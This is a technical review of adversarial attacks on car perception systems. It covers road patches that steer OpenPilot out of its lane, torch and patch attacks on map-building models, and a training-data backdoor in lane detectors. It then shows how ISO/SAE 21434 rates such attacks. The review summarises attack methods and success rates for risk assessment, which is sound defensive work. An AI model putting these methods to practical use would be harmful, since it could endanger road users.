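Sato and colleagues designed an attack to work on roads with painted lines, where lane centering is meant to be used, and to succeed before the driver can react. They used a road patch with a grey pattern that resembles dirt and leaves the real lane lines visible. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to more than 80 car models.

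An attack counted as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. A Toyota RAV4 in the middle of a 3.6-metre highway lane has to move 0.735 metres sideways to reach the edge, or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road.

The study has four parts, and each replaces some of the attack chain with a substitute.

| Test | Real elements | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | video from 40 stretches of Californian road | digital patch, calculated car movement | the car left its lane in 97.5% to 100% of 80 scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
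| Model road at 1:12 scale | printed patch, OpenPilot's own camera | paper road, stationary camera | steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | OpenPilot software | road, car and camera images | collision with a barrier or truck in all 360 runs |
| Toyota Camry | moving car with its own warnings and brakes | false lane data in place of a patch | collision with cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

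No test put a patch on a real road in front of a moving car. The model-road test showed that a printed patch can change the steering command, and the Camry test showed that false lane data can cause a collision. An estimate of system-level success has to assume that the first effect would lead to the second. The model-road results support this to some extent, because the steering command stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from the equivalent of sunrise to an overcast midday. It also stayed above 23 degrees from 45 viewing angles. But the camera was stationary for these measurements, apart from some demonstration videos with a changing view. Vibration and blur at speed, or dirt on the patch, could still reduce the effect.

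The Camry's safety functions prevented none of the ten collisions. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane data. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and Sato and colleagues observed no automatic braking. They suggest that Toyota designed the braking to act only when a collision is extremely likely. Cardboard boxes beside the lane may also be harder for such a system to detect than a car ahead, so these runs are weak evidence of how often it would fail in traffic.

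In the recorded drives, success depended heavily on the patch's size and the skill used to design it. A patch 36 metres long succeeded every time, and one 12 metres long succeeded in 66% of cases. When the team designed the patch for a single camera view, without calculating how the car would move in response, the rates fell to 50% for the longer patch and zero for the shorter one. Painting a plain white line across the same area succeeded in 54% of cases at 36 metres and 2.5% at 12 metres, even though the researchers tried every placement and kept the best. An amateur with a short strip of tape would therefore probably fail on a road with clear markings. A patch 36 metres long and 5.4 metres wide covers nearly 200 square metres, and the team made a separate pattern for each stretch of road and each direction.

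### Comparing 0.9 seconds with 2.5

The 2.5-second reaction time comes from a Californian handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act on it. British guidance uses three seconds, but Sato and colleagues chose the lower figure to avoid overstating their results.

The comparison supports only the claim that most drivers could not stop the car from reaching the lane edge. They might still be able to prevent a crash, because a car at the edge of its lane has not hit anything yet. The figure is also an average for braking in ordinary driving. A driver with both hands on the wheel would feel it turn and might react sooner, while one who relies on the system might take much longer. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working.

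Drivers might also take over before the attack begins if the road looks odd. One survey covered 100 people who were comfortable leaving the system on for a normal road. For the two less visible versions of the patch, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded. The participants saw still images and had no reason to expect danger.

### Maps that a car draws as it drives

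Some newer driving systems combine images from cameras all around the car into a map of road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. Planning software then chooses a path on that map. Lou, Xu and colleagues reported the first physical attacks on this mapping technique in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (September 2025).

They found that the models tend to draw the two sides of a road as symmetric, even without an attack. At a fork where one edge bends away and the other runs straight, a model may draw both edges as straight. MapTR, a widely used model, drew about a third of 100 asymmetric scenes as symmetric, and another model, VectorMapNet, did so in 60 of 100.

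An attacker can make the error more likely by using a bright torch or a printed patch at the roadside to cover the bend in the camera image. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model to design the patch, but only needs to be able to query it for the torch attack. Lou and colleagues used 100 recorded frames to test attacks meant to hide a turn or make it seem to begin too early.

| Result in 100 recorded frames | No attack | Torch | Patch |
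|---|---|---|---|
| Planner cannot reach at least one destination (hidden turn) | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| A planned path crosses the real road edge (early turn) | 10% | 27% | 21% |

The destination was unreachable in 44% of frames under attack, but it was already unreachable in 27% without one, so the attack added 17 percentage points. Much of the attack's effect also required no insight into the model's weakness. Placing a torch in the best of several randomly chosen positions raised the share of unsafe paths to 22%, compared with 27% for the full method.

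These rates apply only to asymmetric scenes, which made up 407 of the 2,095 usable frames in the dataset. Someone estimating exposure would have to count the forks and merges on a route instead of measuring its length.

Lou and colleagues then used a test car with six cameras at eight places on closed roads in an industrial park. The torch hid the turn at all eight places and the patch hid it at seven, although the model had already missed one turn without interference. The early-turn attack worked at three places with the torch and two with the patch. These are model-level results, because the researchers took images at a chosen point on each approach and checked the map the model drew from them. The car did not drive off the road, and the interference weakens once the car has passed the torch or patch, so a later frame might correct the map in time.

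In one test, a passing vehicle caused the same error by briefly blocking the view of the bend. Many such failures on real roads would therefore involve no attacker, and a crash report alone might not show whether an attack was the cause.

### A detector trained to fail

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses that a trained model already has. In a backdoor attack, someone adds altered examples to the training data so that the model learns to fail whenever it detects a particular object, called the trigger. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao et al., August 2025) describes an attack that used an image generator to insert natural-looking mud or traffic cones into road photographs. These images, paired with false lane positions, made up 10% of the training set.

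The altered model performed almost normally on ordinary images. One detector's accuracy on a large set of road photographs fell only from 75.0% to 74.2%, a change that a routine check could easily miss. When mud was present, the attack made the detector report shifted lanes with a 74% success rate. Retraining on clean images lowered that rate only to 64%.

The physical test used two types of cone at four closed-road sites, by day and night. In 100 photographs, the attack had a 57% success rate, defined for this kind of attack as the share of lane points that fall within 20 pixels of the intended position. This rate does not measure how often a car would leave its lane, and no car used the model's output to steer.

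It is also conditional on the attacker having planted the backdoor, which is much less likely than someone putting a cone on a road. The attacker needs access to the training data and has to know which model the manufacturer will use. The larger dataset in the study has about 88,000 training images, so altering 10% of them means altering about 8,800. The altered images have to get past any checks the manufacturer makes, and the backdoor has to survive later retraining.

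The attempt rate for such an attack is the number of attempts per year against a dataset or supplier, and does not depend on the number of roads in a city. The estimate must also include the probability that the altered data ends up in a released model. If it does, every car with that software has the backdoor, and exposure depends on how many of them encounter the trigger. If ordinary cones can activate the backdoor, roadworks would do so without further action by the attacker. A backdoor most likely causes no failures for years and then perhaps thousands within days, whereas a road patch causes a few local failures per attempt.

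### Which measure indicates harm

The studies measure success with metrics that cannot be converted into one another. Detection accuracy is how closely the detected lane points or road edges match the real ones. Lateral deviation is how far the car moves sideways from the path it would otherwise have taken. Time outside the lane is how long the car stays across the line before it is corrected.

Detection accuracy is the easiest measure to obtain but the least informative about harm. In the early-turn attack of Lou and colleagues, the torch lowered the model's overall map accuracy only from 47.1% to 44.4%, yet the share of unsafe paths almost tripled. A rival search method reduced road-edge detection accuracy slightly more but produced fewer unsafe paths. Harm depends on where on the road an error occurs, and accuracy averaged over the whole map does not show that.

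A short calculation shows what the other two measures add. Suppose an attack turns a car two degrees away from the direction of its lane and the driver takes over after 2.5 seconds. The sideways movement is

sideways movement = speed × sin(2°) × time

With 0.735 metres between the car and the lane edge, the result depends strongly on speed.

| | 28 mph | 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the car reaches the lane edge | 1.7 s | 0.7 s |
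| Sideways movement when the driver takes over | 1.1 m | 2.5 m |
| Distance beyond the lane edge at that moment | 0.4 m | 1.8 m |
| Time outside the lane before the driver takes over | 0.8 s | 1.8 s |

The detection error is the same in both columns, but at 28 mph the car is slightly over the line when the driver takes over, while at 65 mph most of it is in the next lane. Lateral deviation therefore indicates what the car could hit, provided the study also reports the car's speed and how long the deviation took.

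The time a vehicle spends outside its lane helps estimate the chance that it meets something there. If an oncoming vehicle passes every 20 seconds on average, the chance of meeting one is about 9% during 1.8 seconds and about 4% during 0.8 seconds. On an empty road, this chance is close to zero however far the vehicle deviates, and beside a concrete barrier, the chance of meeting another vehicle no longer matters. These figures exclude the time the driver needs to steer back.

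Lateral deviation within a stated reaction time is thus a reasonable measure of S, the system-level success rate, for lane centering. C, the chance of harm after an uncorrected failure, has to be estimated from traffic and road data. The 100% collision rates reported by Sato and colleagues cannot be used for C, because the researchers had put a barrier, a truck or boxes where the car would hit them.

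### From one system to others

The evidence on lane attacks against production cars comes mainly from one Tesla model with 2018 software and from a Camry with OpenPilot installed, which was tested without a patch on the road. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues also misled a Tesla with projected images, including false lane lines, but Jing and colleagues note that this works only in the dark and is easy for a driver to notice. The newer studies did not extend this evidence to other cars on sale. Lou and colleagues used a test car with a published research model, Liao and colleagues used photographs, and Nguyen and colleagues used small robots in their March 2026 experiments. No test of lane attacks is comparable to the test of sign attacks on four commercial cars.

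Even within OpenPilot, attacks designed for one version work less well on others. Sato and colleagues attacked three versions of its lane network. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time on the version they were designed for, but 63% of the time on average on another version. The 97.5% rate was measured on a version from December 2019, for an attacker with full knowledge of it.

The map attacks also lost some of their effect when transferred to another model. When Lou and colleagues designed attacks on MapTR and tested them on VectorMapNet, the share of frames with unreachable destinations still rose by up to 15 percentage points, but the share of unsafe paths, which are more dangerous, did not change significantly. Adding lidar reduced the attacks' impact but did not eliminate it.

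Both teams expect commercial systems to be vulnerable too. Sato and colleagues argue that neural networks in general are open to such attacks, and Lou and colleagues argue that symmetrical roads dominate everyone's training data. These are good reasons to think that some attack exists for most systems, but they don't show how often a particular patch would work on a particular car. Nobody has measured the gap between published rates and results on commercial cars for lane attacks, but it could be smaller than it was for signs, because a car cannot rely on a remembered lane as it can on a remembered sign.

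For an OpenPilot car with that old software, an analyst could reasonably start with a high S and reduce it to account for the untested step from a printed patch to a moving car. For any other car, the studies justify testing but do not provide a value for S. A lane test is harder to arrange than one with a traffic sign. OpenPilot did not engage below 28 mph on the Camry, and Sato and colleagues had no access to a private track where they could lay a patch across the road.

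## Rating how feasible an attack is under ISO/SAE 21434

A car maker usually has to assess an attack before anyone has tried it on the car. The industry's procedure for this is the threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, which rates the effort an attack takes and so does not need a measured success rate. For the patched stop sign, the feasibility rating can range from very low to high, depending on which of three example methods the analyst uses and on a few judgements about the attacker.

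### What is binding and what is an example

Clause 15 of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) contains the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Each provision has a code that marks it as a requirement (RQ), a recommendation (RC) or a permission (PM). The steps and scales are requirements. A company that follows the standard must rate impact on four levels from negligible to severe, rate the feasibility of each attack path on four levels from very low to high, and give each threat scenario a risk value from 1 to 5. It must also take the safety part of the impact rating from ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard.

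The standard does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility. Recommendation RC-15-11 offers three approaches, based on attack potential, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) or the attack vector. The point values and thresholds in Annex G and the risk matrix in Annex H are only examples. In *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci list this freedom among the standard's limits, along with the lack of any threshold above which a company has to act. Two companies can therefore both comply with the standard but rate the same patch differently and respond to it differently.

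Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting have experience assessing companies against the standard. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (2025), they warn that "these are only recommendations" is a weak argument for using a method other than the standard's examples, because assessors should treat the recommended methods as the state of the technology.

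### From the asset to the attack path

The analyst first defines the item, meaning the components that together provide one vehicle function. For the patched stop sign, the item is the sign-reading function, which consists of the forward camera, the software, the dashboard symbol and, in the variant, the connection to the brakes. The sign itself is outside the item, in what the standard calls the operational environment.

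An asset is something in the item that has value and a property worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here the asset is the sign reader's output, and the property is integrity, because the output should match the signs on the road. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) also lists perception outputs as an asset and integrity as the property to protect.

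A damage scenario describes the harm to road users, in this case that the car enters the junction without stopping and hits a crossing vehicle. The threat scenario is the loss that leads to this harm. Here, the sign reader's output loses its integrity and omits a stop sign in plain view. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives a more conventional example, in which forged messages to the brake controller destroy the integrity of the braking function and the car brakes fully at high speed.

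The attack path is the set of deliberate actions that brings the threat scenario about. For the patch, it looks like this:

1. The attacker designs a pattern on a public detector, or copies one.
2. The attacker prints it.
3. The attacker sticks it on the sign.
4. The sign reader of a passing car fails to register the sign at any point in the approach.
5. The stop symbol does not appear or, in the variant, the car does not brake.

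The attacker carries out only the first three steps. A car will normally obey a forged message once the attacker can send one it accepts, but it may still read a patched sign correctly even if the attacker makes no mistakes. The feasibility scales were made for attacks like the forged message, and they have no separate entry for the uncertainty about whether a patch will work.

Several paths can lead to the same threat scenario. The standard's example of how to combine their feasibility ratings is to give the scenario the highest one. Instead of using the patch, someone could put a bin bag over the sign, which takes a few seconds and no expertise, and also hides the sign from the driver. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe one path as dominating another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more time, skill, knowledge, access or equipment. While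 a dominating path exists, the dominated path cannot raise the scenario's rating.

By that definition, the bag dominates the patch, and an analyst could drop the patch from the TARA. One possible objection is that a sign reader that fails to read a covered sign is working correctly, so the bag does not compromise the asset at all. Another is that the patch could last longer, because a driver or road worker will soon notice a covered stop sign but may ignore a legible one with a sticker on it. Many more cars could then encounter the patch. That difference belongs to exposure (E), which none of the five attack-potential factors measures.

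### How bad the outcome would be

Analysts rate each damage scenario for its safety, financial, operational and privacy impact. According to Röttgermann and colleagues, the standard lets analysts focus on the most critical category, which for the stop sign is safety. ISO 26262 grades severity as no injuries, light and moderate injuries, severe and life-threatening injuries, or fatal injuries. A side-on collision at 30 mph can kill, so an analyst who considers severity alone would rate the impact as severe.

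The driver's influence on the outcome complicates this rating. Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami (2024), in *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems*, note that the standard lets analysts consider controllability, the chance that someone can still prevent the harm, if they justify doing so. They score severity and controllability from 0 to 3, where a controllability of 3 means hard or impossible to control, and average the two scores. A fatal collision (severity 3) that a driver can easily avoid (controllability 1) therefore scores 2.

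In the basic example, the car only displays the sign, and the driver can see the red octagon. In the variant, the car brakes by itself, and the driver may have come to expect it to stop. The calculations below therefore use a major impact rating for the basic example and a severe one for the variant. Both ratings are judgements, and another analyst could defend a severe rating for the basic example too.

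### Rating by distance

The attack-vector method is the simplest of the three. It rates feasibility by how remote the attacker can be from the item, on the assumption that more remote attacks are easier to carry out.

| Attack vector | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| Network | high |
| Adjacent | medium |
| Local | low |
| Physical | very low |

If the patch counts as a physical attack, its feasibility rating is very low, regardless of the pattern, the attacker or the car's software.

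The CVSS method considers three more properties. Security teams mainly use CVSS to score software flaws, and the method borrows the part of it that measures exploitability:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

In this formula, E, C and U mean different things than they do in the estimate of harmful events per year.

| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| V, attack vector | network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
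| C, attack complexity | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| P, privileges required | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| U, interaction by another user | none 0.85, required 0.62 |

| Exploitability | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| 2.96–3.89 | high |
| 2.00–2.95 | medium |
| 1.06–1.99 | low |
| 0.12–1.05 | very low |

These values are from CVSS version 3.1. *ACTISM* (2024), a method for modelling threats to vehicles, also uses version 3.1 rather than the newer 4.0, because 3.1 is more widely adopted in industry tools and processes.

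The patch needs no privileges on the car's computer (0.85) and no help from another user (0.85), if driving past does not count as help. The attack's complexity is high (0.44), since success depends on light, angle and software that the attacker does not control. With a physical attack vector (0.20), the score is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52, which is very low.

More favourable assumptions make no difference to the rating. With low complexity, the score is

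8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91

and this is the highest value that any physical path can reach. The very low band extends to 1.05. Breier and Hou derived this cap in October 2026 while studying attacks on car electronics, such as reading secrets through a debug port or disturbing a chip with electromagnetic pulses. They observe that an open debug port exposing a key shared by a whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip.

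They also examined ten published attacks of this type, from 2008 to 2025, on targets ranging from keyless entry to a car's central computer. All ten succeeded, but both methods rate their feasibility as very low. Because the selection included only successful attacks, it cannot show how often a very low rating is wrong, though it does show that the rating is not evidence that an attack will fail.

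### Rating by effort

The third method adds up points for attack-potential factors, and a higher sum means a harder attack. The factors come from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, up to 1 week 1, up to 1 month 4, up to 6 months 17, more than 6 months 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
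| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

| Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | high |
| 14–19 | medium |
| 20–24 | low |
| 25 or more | very low |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Suppose an expert in fooling neural networks (6) spends up to a month (4) using a published detector (0) to design a pattern for a street sign. The attacker needs only a few minutes at the sign, which is in a public place (1), and an ordinary printer (0). The scores add up to 11, so the feasibility is high.

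That result is sensitive to the assumptions about knowledge and time. The attacker may need knowledge of the car's own model, which the manufacturer would treat as confidential (7 points). The work may also take longer than a month, which would raise the points for time from 4 to 17.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
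| Up to a month, public knowledge | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | high |
| Up to a month, confidential knowledge | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | medium |
| Up to six months, public knowledge | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | low |
| Up to six months, confidential knowledge | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 31 | very low |

The same sticker on the same sign can therefore get any of the four ratings, largely because of how the standard scores elapsed time. A five-week project scores 13 points more than a four-week one, which is enough to move the sticker's rating from high to low, skipping medium. Counting a rented test car as specialised equipment adds only 4 points to the 11, but that still changes the rating to medium.

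Breier and Hou found the same range of feasibility ratings for an electromagnetic attack on the software check a car computer runs at startup. They rated feasibility very low for the first attacker, who needs months to find the right position and timing. They rated it high, medium or low for a follower who repeats a published procedure, depending on how much access the follower has to the unit. They recommend rating for the follower, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and attack methods spread in that time.

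For the patch, a follower is someone who downloads a pattern already known to work on a particular car, prints it and puts it up. This takes at most a day and no expertise, so the sum falls to 1. But a patch can stop working more easily than a stolen key. The sign reader may change with a software update, and in the tests on OpenPilot, patches designed for one version of the lane network worked much less well on another. A follower's rating should therefore include the software version.

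Test results can settle some of these assumptions. The two patches that hid a stop sign from a production car in the 2025 tests were made using public detectors, so an analyst rating that car has no reason to add 7 points for confidential knowledge. This doesn't apply to the markings that steered a Tesla into the oncoming lane, because the researchers could read the network's output while designing them.

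The method at least separates attacks that the other two rate the same. The dirty road patch also used public software, and an expert might design one within a month. But covering nearly 200 square metres of a busy road unnoticed is difficult (10 points), which brings the sum to 20 and the feasibility rating to low. The road patch and the stop-sign patch both have very low feasibility when rated by attack vector.

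The points do not distinguish an attack that works from one that usually fails. A poster that imitates a traffic sign takes about the same skill, time, access and equipment as a patch that hides one, so both score about 11. But imitation signs fooled production cars in nearly every run, while most hiding patches failed.

### Is a sticker on a sign physical access?

The attack-vector and CVSS methods give very low ratings because they class the attack as "physical". In CVSS, a physical vector means that the attacker has to touch or handle the vulnerable component. Here that component is the sign reader inside the car, but the attacker touches only a sign, perhaps days before the car arrives, and can be far away when it does.

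None of the other labels fits well either. "Network" covers attacks that can come from anywhere over a connection, but someone has to go to the junction to place a sticker. "Local" normally implies access to the target computer. "Adjacent" may be the closest match. It describes an attacker within a limited range, such as someone using a car's Bluetooth connection, and a camera also takes in outside signals over a limited range, a few tens of metres for a stop sign.

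The choice has large consequences. The table uses no privileges and no user interaction throughout.

| Label for the patch | Attack-vector method | CVSS, high complexity | CVSS, low complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | very low | 0.52, very low | 0.91, very low |
| Local | low | 1.44, low | 2.52, medium |
| Adjacent | medium | 1.62, low | 2.84, medium |
| Network | high | 2.22, medium | 3.89, high |

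The case against keeping the physical label seems stronger than the case for it. Needing to handle a car makes an attack harder because cars are locked, move about and belong to people who notice tampering, and an attacker has to start again with each one. A stop sign stands unguarded in a public place, and every car that passes is exposed to the same patch. The argument for keeping the label is that the vector is supposed to capture how far an attacker can reach, and one person can put stickers on signs at only so many junctions in a night.

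Breier and Hou leave this question open. Their analysis covers attacks on chips and debug ports, and they state that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility. For physical attacks on hardware, they advise rating by attack potential where the outcome matters, because the other two methods determine the result in advance. The same reason applies to the patch.

An analyst must also include the patch, even though the road sign is not part of the car. The asset is the sign reader's output, which is inside the car, and an attack path is any set of deliberate actions that compromises that asset, wherever the attacker carries them out. The standard excludes systems outside the vehicle from its scope, but this means that a car maker need not protect the sign itself, not that the analyst can ignore attacks that use it.

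### From rating to risk value

The example matrix in Annex H combines impact and feasibility.

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

For the patched stop sign, it gives the following values.

| Rating of the patch | Feasibility | Car only displays the sign (major) | Car brakes by itself (severe) |
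|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, physical | very low | 1 | 2 |
| CVSS, physical, at most 0.91 | very low | 1 | 2 |
| Attack potential, 11 points | high | 4 | 5 |
| Attack potential, 18 points | medium | 3 | 4 |
| Attack potential, 24 points | low | 2 | 3 |
| Attack potential, 31 points | very low | 1 | 2 |

For the car that brakes by itself, the risk value ranges from 2 to 5, and all of these values come from the standard's own example numbers. Breier and Hou report that companies commonly take measures when the value is 3 or higher. With the example matrix, a physical attack rated by attack vector or CVSS never gets a risk value above 2, however severe its impact, so a company using that threshold will never take measures against it.

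The last step is to decide how to treat the risk. At a value of 5, the manufacturer would probably reduce the risk, for example by checking the camera against a stored map, or remove it by not letting the car rely on the camera alone at stop signs. At a value of 2, it would probably accept the risk. If it accepts the risk based on assumptions, it has to record the reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it can then monitor. For the patch, the claim might be that no published pattern hides stop signs from this camera. A single conference paper could disprove that, so someone has to keep checking new research.

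### A published rating for comparison

Pavlitska and colleagues carried out a TARA in April 2026 for perception networks in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. In one of their threat scenarios, which is similar to the patched sign, a sticker on a vehicle makes the road appear empty to the network, so the car fails to detect a collision threat. They rate the impact as high because the car could crash, the feasibility as medium because the attacker needs physical proximity, and the risk as high. They propose making the network more robust, partly by training it on adversarial examples. They also rate the feasibility of placing a specially made object in the scene as medium, because the attacker needs physical access.

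The attack-vector method would give a physical attack a very low feasibility rating. The attack-potential method can reproduce the medium rating if access to the vehicle counts as a moderate window of opportunity (4 points) rather than an easy one (1 point). This raises the score for the stop-sign patch from 11 to 14, the lowest score in the medium band. An attacker who puts the sticker on their own car has unlimited access (0 points), which gives a score of 10 and a high rating.

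Pavlitska and colleagues support each rating with a short phrase and don't score the five factors, so it is unclear which of these attackers they had in mind. They also use only low, medium and high as ratings, so a "high" impact could correspond to either major or severe in the standard. At medium feasibility, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 3 for major impact and 4 for severe.

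Their highest feasibility rating goes to an attacker who uploads manipulated images into the training data, which they describe as "easy injection". That may be fair for a dataset that anyone can contribute to, but for a manufacturer's own data it is hard to reconcile with the 2025 lane-detection backdoor, where altered images made up 10% of the training set. An expert (6) who needs a month (4), confidential knowledge of the dataset (7) and difficult access (10) scores 27, which corresponds to very low feasibility.

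### Mistakes an assessor can spot

Some errors can be spotted from the paperwork alone, such as entering "adversarial patch" as a threat scenario. Breier and Hou, who provide a list of review criteria, warn against this for hardware attacks. A technique belongs in the attack path, and the threat scenario should name the asset and the property it loses. Otherwise the analyst is likely to overlook other ways of causing the same loss, such as the bin bag. A related error is rating the impact by the technique's sophistication, when only the consequences for road users should count.

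Point tables from different sources are easy to mix up. Abouelnaga and Jakobs print a table from EVITA, an earlier research project on vehicle security, which gives 10 points for work of up to six months. Röttgermann and colleagues print one that gives 4 points for six months and label it table I.7 of the standard, although the annexes of the 2021 edition end at H. The slowest and best-informed patch attacker in the calculation above scores 31 with the standard's example values, 24 with EVITA's and 18 with the third table. These scores rate the feasibility of the same attack as very low, low and medium respectively, so a TARA should state which table it uses.

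The five scores also have to describe the same attacker and the whole path. A rating should not combine the short time needed by someone who copies a known pattern with the confidential knowledge of the person who designed it. For paths with several steps, *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a tool, DefenseWeaver, that scores each step on the five factors before it rates the whole path. *Risk Assessment Graphs* adds the points of steps that must all succeed. Adding works for time, but if a single expert carries out two steps, it counts the expertise twice and makes the attack look harder than it is.

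Impact can also be counted twice. The feasibility method uses only the exploitability part of CVSS, but the complete CVSS score also includes the damage done, and *ACTISM* lists those impact metrics in its feasibility step. An analyst who put the complete score into the risk matrix would count the damage as both feasibility and impact. Likewise, an analyst who has already lowered the impact rating because the driver will probably stop should not lower the result again for the same reason.

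Analysts conducting a TARA may also assume that a safeguard works just because it exists. Breier and Hou do not accept the presence or description of a countermeasure as evidence that it works. Common safeguards for perception systems are tracking, sensor fusion and adversarial training. Khan and colleagues found no evidence that fusion works as a safeguard, even in the papers that recommend it.

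The mistake most specific to adversarial attacks is to combine a white-box success rate with a knowledge rating of "public". An analyst could cite the 98.8% white-box rate of Jia's hiding attack as evidence that the path works, yet enter zero points for knowledge because the pattern came from a public model. But an attack on a production car is white-box only if the attacker knows that car's own model. Without that knowledge, the attack failed on all four cars in the 2025 tests.

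The error with the largest effect on the result is rating an attack path that nobody has shown to work on the target. The standard defines feasibility as the ease of *successfully* carrying out an attack. The 11 points measure the effort of making a patch and putting it up, so they are a feasibility rating only if the patch then hides the sign. For the production car that two patches fooled in 2025, 11 is a reasonable score. All six patterns failed on the other car tested with patched stop signs, so that car has no known attack path to rate.

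A very low rating for the second car would also be unjustified, because six failed patterns are only a limited check. Breier and Hou argue for hardware that such a rating is a claim of strong resistance, whether or not anyone has checked it. Their rule is to give no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it, which here would mean keeping the 11 points until the manufacturer has tested its own camera against a wider set of patches. This rule is sensible for deciding what to test, but it also means that a high rating can stand for an attack that has failed in every trial. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of patterns, the software version and the number of approaches behind each rating.

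## Estimating how often anyone will try

A feasibility rating measures the effort an attack takes, so an analyst needs separate evidence to estimate the attempt rate, A. That evidence can come from records of past incidents or from reasoning about attackers' motives and the resources an attack requires. Records count real events, but they miss attacks that nobody recognised and are a poor guide to attackers who have not started yet. Reasoning can cover new attackers and methods, but its assumptions are hard to check.

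### What the incident records contain

No confirmed adversarial attack on a car's perception system outside research seems to have become public by early December 2026. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a 2024 paper led from the European Commission's research centre, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues report that experts generally assume the known failures of vision systems on real roads were not caused by attacks. They also know of no incident in which someone poisoned a vehicle's training data. They think the field lacks realistic models of the attacker because there are many academic attacks but few real incidents.

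The same paper sorts attacks by how close the evidence comes to a real road:

| Level | What someone has shown |
|---|---|
| I | the weakness exists in a type of algorithm that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection |
| II | it exists on a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs |
| III | it exists in a vehicle or similar testbed, for example a car whose driver knows about the test |
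| IV | it affects a vehicle on the road |

The patched stop sign is at level III because two patches hid a sign from a production car in the 2025 tests. A weakness can appear at level III or IV even if no one has studied it at the lower levels. Level IV doesn't necessarily mean an attack. The paper assigns that level to a Tesla's crash with a truck, though it describes the cause as probably benign. An analyst can use the levels to decide whether an attack is realistic enough to need an attempt rate, but not to estimate that rate.

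Official collections of car security reports are broader. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in the car industry from February 2024 to March 2025. According to heise online's news report *BSI*, 18 concerned weaknesses that an attacker could reach over the internet, while most involved weaknesses that required physical access or at least proximity, for instance to connect by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Of the 59 reports that the BSI classified by origin, 46 came from security analyses or research.

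The other 13 are not a count of attacks, because the collection mixes vulnerabilities with incidents and another 48 reports have no such classification. The 107 reports also can't be converted into a rate per car, because a single finding can affect many cars. One of them, a chain of twelve flaws in a Czech manufacturer's infotainment system, affected an estimated 1.4 million vehicles.

The agency's announcement, published in Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), describes criminal use of the reported vulnerabilities as rather rare so far. It also lists manipulated inputs to AI components and sensors as a new risk. The reported rarity is mild evidence that few people attack cars for criminal purposes. It is weaker evidence that patch attacks are rare, because someone who finds a strange sticker on a stop sign would probably tell the local road authority, if anyone, rather than a federal cybersecurity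 agency.

The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), written by European governments, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, identified 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles. These are possible events rather than recorded ones, and the match with the German number is a coincidence. The assessment has a section on sensing systems, but its summary emphasizes vehicle control, decision-making software, communications and suppliers that a government might pressure more than sensing.

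### The nearest comparisons

People tampered with stop signs long before cars had cameras. In Florida in 1996, three teenagers died when they drove through a junction where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three other young people of manslaughter for removing it, and an appeal court later overturned the convictions. The case shows that some people will interfere with a safety sign for no obvious gain, and that it can be hard to establish who did what, even after a fatal crash and a trial.

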